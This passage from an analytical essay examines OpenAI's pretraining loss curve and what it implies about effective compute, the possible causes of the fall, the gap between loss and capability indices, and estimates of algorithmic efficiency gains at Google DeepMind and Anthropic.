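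Most of the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 happened within a year. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, although almost three years separated them (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Losses began to fall clearly with GPT-5.3. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation that pretraining has not stopped improving.

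A scaling law can turn the fall into a rise in effective compute, but the answer depends on the irreducible loss. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, Pachocki concedes that nobody knows this floor. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, different floors give these results:

| Assumed irreducible loss | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 |
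|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5x | 7x |
| 0.3 | 3.8x | 21x |
| 0.5 | 6.8x | 134x |
| 0.6 | 12x | about 1,200x |

These figures are rough because the exponent comes from small models trained on web text, but they show that OpenAI's data are consistent with a hundredfold rise in the effective compute of pretraining. Effective compute includes the chips as well as the algorithms, so such a rise could come from either or both.

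### Why OpenAI's losses fell

Much of the fall could come from work that OpenAI had put off. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the codename for its pretrained model of about March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. Spud appeared close to the break in METR's graph. GPT-6.2 Astra followed about five or six months later, which by outside estimates is long enough for another very large training run. On this account, people did the research at an ordinary pace, but the results arrived all at once.

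Training compute for leading models grows about 18x in two years at the rate Gundlach and colleagues use, 4.2x a year. Algorithmic progress at 3x a year comes to 9x over the same period. Together they give roughly 160x, slightly more than the 134x in the table for a floor of 0.5, so that figure could be explained without any speed-up from AI. A floor of 0.6 would leave a good deal more to explain.

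Part of the break could also be measurement error. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the pattern, but he points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o and that the graph may not correct for the change. The new tokenizer tends to split text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, models from 2024 and 2025 would look worse than they were, and the earlier trend would look too flat. But this would not produce a fall between models that share a tokenizer.

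Newer models could also have a lower loss because OpenAI trained them on more code, or on code more like its own. That would improve their predictions on this test set more than on other text.

The evidence that AI has helped comes mostly from OpenAI's statements about its own work. Pachocki writes that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms and to help check and monitor models. He thinks a similar surge of basic advances could come as soon as 2027. His account is credible because he can see the work, but he doesn't say how much of the 2026 gains came from AI. Larger runs and a backlog of human research seem to best explain most of the fall, though AI may also have contributed.

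### Equal loss, different capability

OpenAI's loss departs from its earlier trend, but its scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index and METR's own index, MCI, do not. METR uses MCI in its November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note of December 5 about the mismatch between loss and capability scores. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model with a lower loss may gain less from reasoning at length than an older one did, so its total score rises less than its pretraining would suggest.

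Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve a day earlier, in reply to Pachocki. Loss falls over time at both companies. Kaplan finds loss excellent for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't capture later gains, such as those that separate o3 from GPT-4o. It missed even larger gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a long period in which OpenAI's loss stayed flat while its models improved enormously.

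Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open-weight reasoning models with equal pretraining loss. Their scores on Epoch AI's index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was much the same whether he measured loss on code, web text or mixed training data. Ivanov is unsure whether leading companies' models behave similarly, but if they do, about half of their recent progress would not show up in a loss curve.

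Loss can therefore fall sharply while capability grows at its usual rate, if progress in pretraining speeds up and gains from other sources slow down. OpenAI's data are good evidence of a burst of progress in pretraining, but much weaker evidence that the compute needed for a given level of ability suddenly began to fall faster.

### Google DeepMind's steady pace

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's article "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet", the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

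In an interview published on November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the recent gains, according to The News International. He used the term to mean AI helping to build its successors.

Both statements can be true. AI might do much of the research while the work gets harder, which would keep the pace steady. Some of the gains Kavukcuoglu had in mind may also have come after the October figures. But the measured index deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, and it suggests that writing most of a company's code with AI is not enough to speed up the company's progress. The index is also a reason not to assume that Anthropic's acceleration is typical.

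### How near the gains come to a hundredfold saving

None of the three companies has published a series of compute multipliers, so any figure for efficiency has to come from an indirect calculation. For Anthropic, one can apply Cotra's second step to the whole of METR's range. The table assumes that compute multipliers and training compute contributed equally before October 2025. It starts either from Ho and colleagues' 3x a year for pretraining or from the 6x that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found with post-training included:

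| Overall progress, compared with before | Growth of compute multipliers | Starting from 3x a year | Starting from 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x as fast | 1.6x as fast | 100x in 31 months | 100x in 19 months |
| 2x as fast | 3x as fast | 100x in 17 months | 100x in 10 months |
| 3x as fast | 5x as fast | 100x in 10 months | 100x in 6 months |

AECI includes the effects of post-training, so 6x is the more suitable starting point. From that starting point, on METR's central estimate, Anthropic would have cut the compute it needed by more than a hundredfold in the year to October 2026. Methods from a year earlier would have needed over 10^28 FLOP to match a model Anthropic trained with 10^26.

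That result is uncertain because the 6x rate has a range of 1x to 50x a year, and because the calculation assumes that each extra point of AECI corresponds to the same proportional rise in effective compute. Nobody has tested it directly by trying to match a 2026 model with 2025 methods and 100 times the compute. METR's private estimates of algorithmic progress could show whether the saving is closer to 10x or 100x. The public evidence can't, but it makes a hundredfold saving within one or two years look plausible at Anthropic's current pace.

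A saving of that kind would have built up over a series of models. The largest single step visible at Anthropic, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, is much smaller. On the company's chart, AECI rose by roughly 8 points in the two months between those models, about as much as it had risen in six months before. If a year of earlier progress was equivalent to a tenfold rise in effective compute, as Davidson and Houlden assume, that step was equivalent to about 3x, including any increase in training compute. The fall in OpenAI's losses may reflect a larger gain, but assuming a loss floor of 0.5, removing the 18x due to bigger training runs leaves less than 8x for algorithms and data together.
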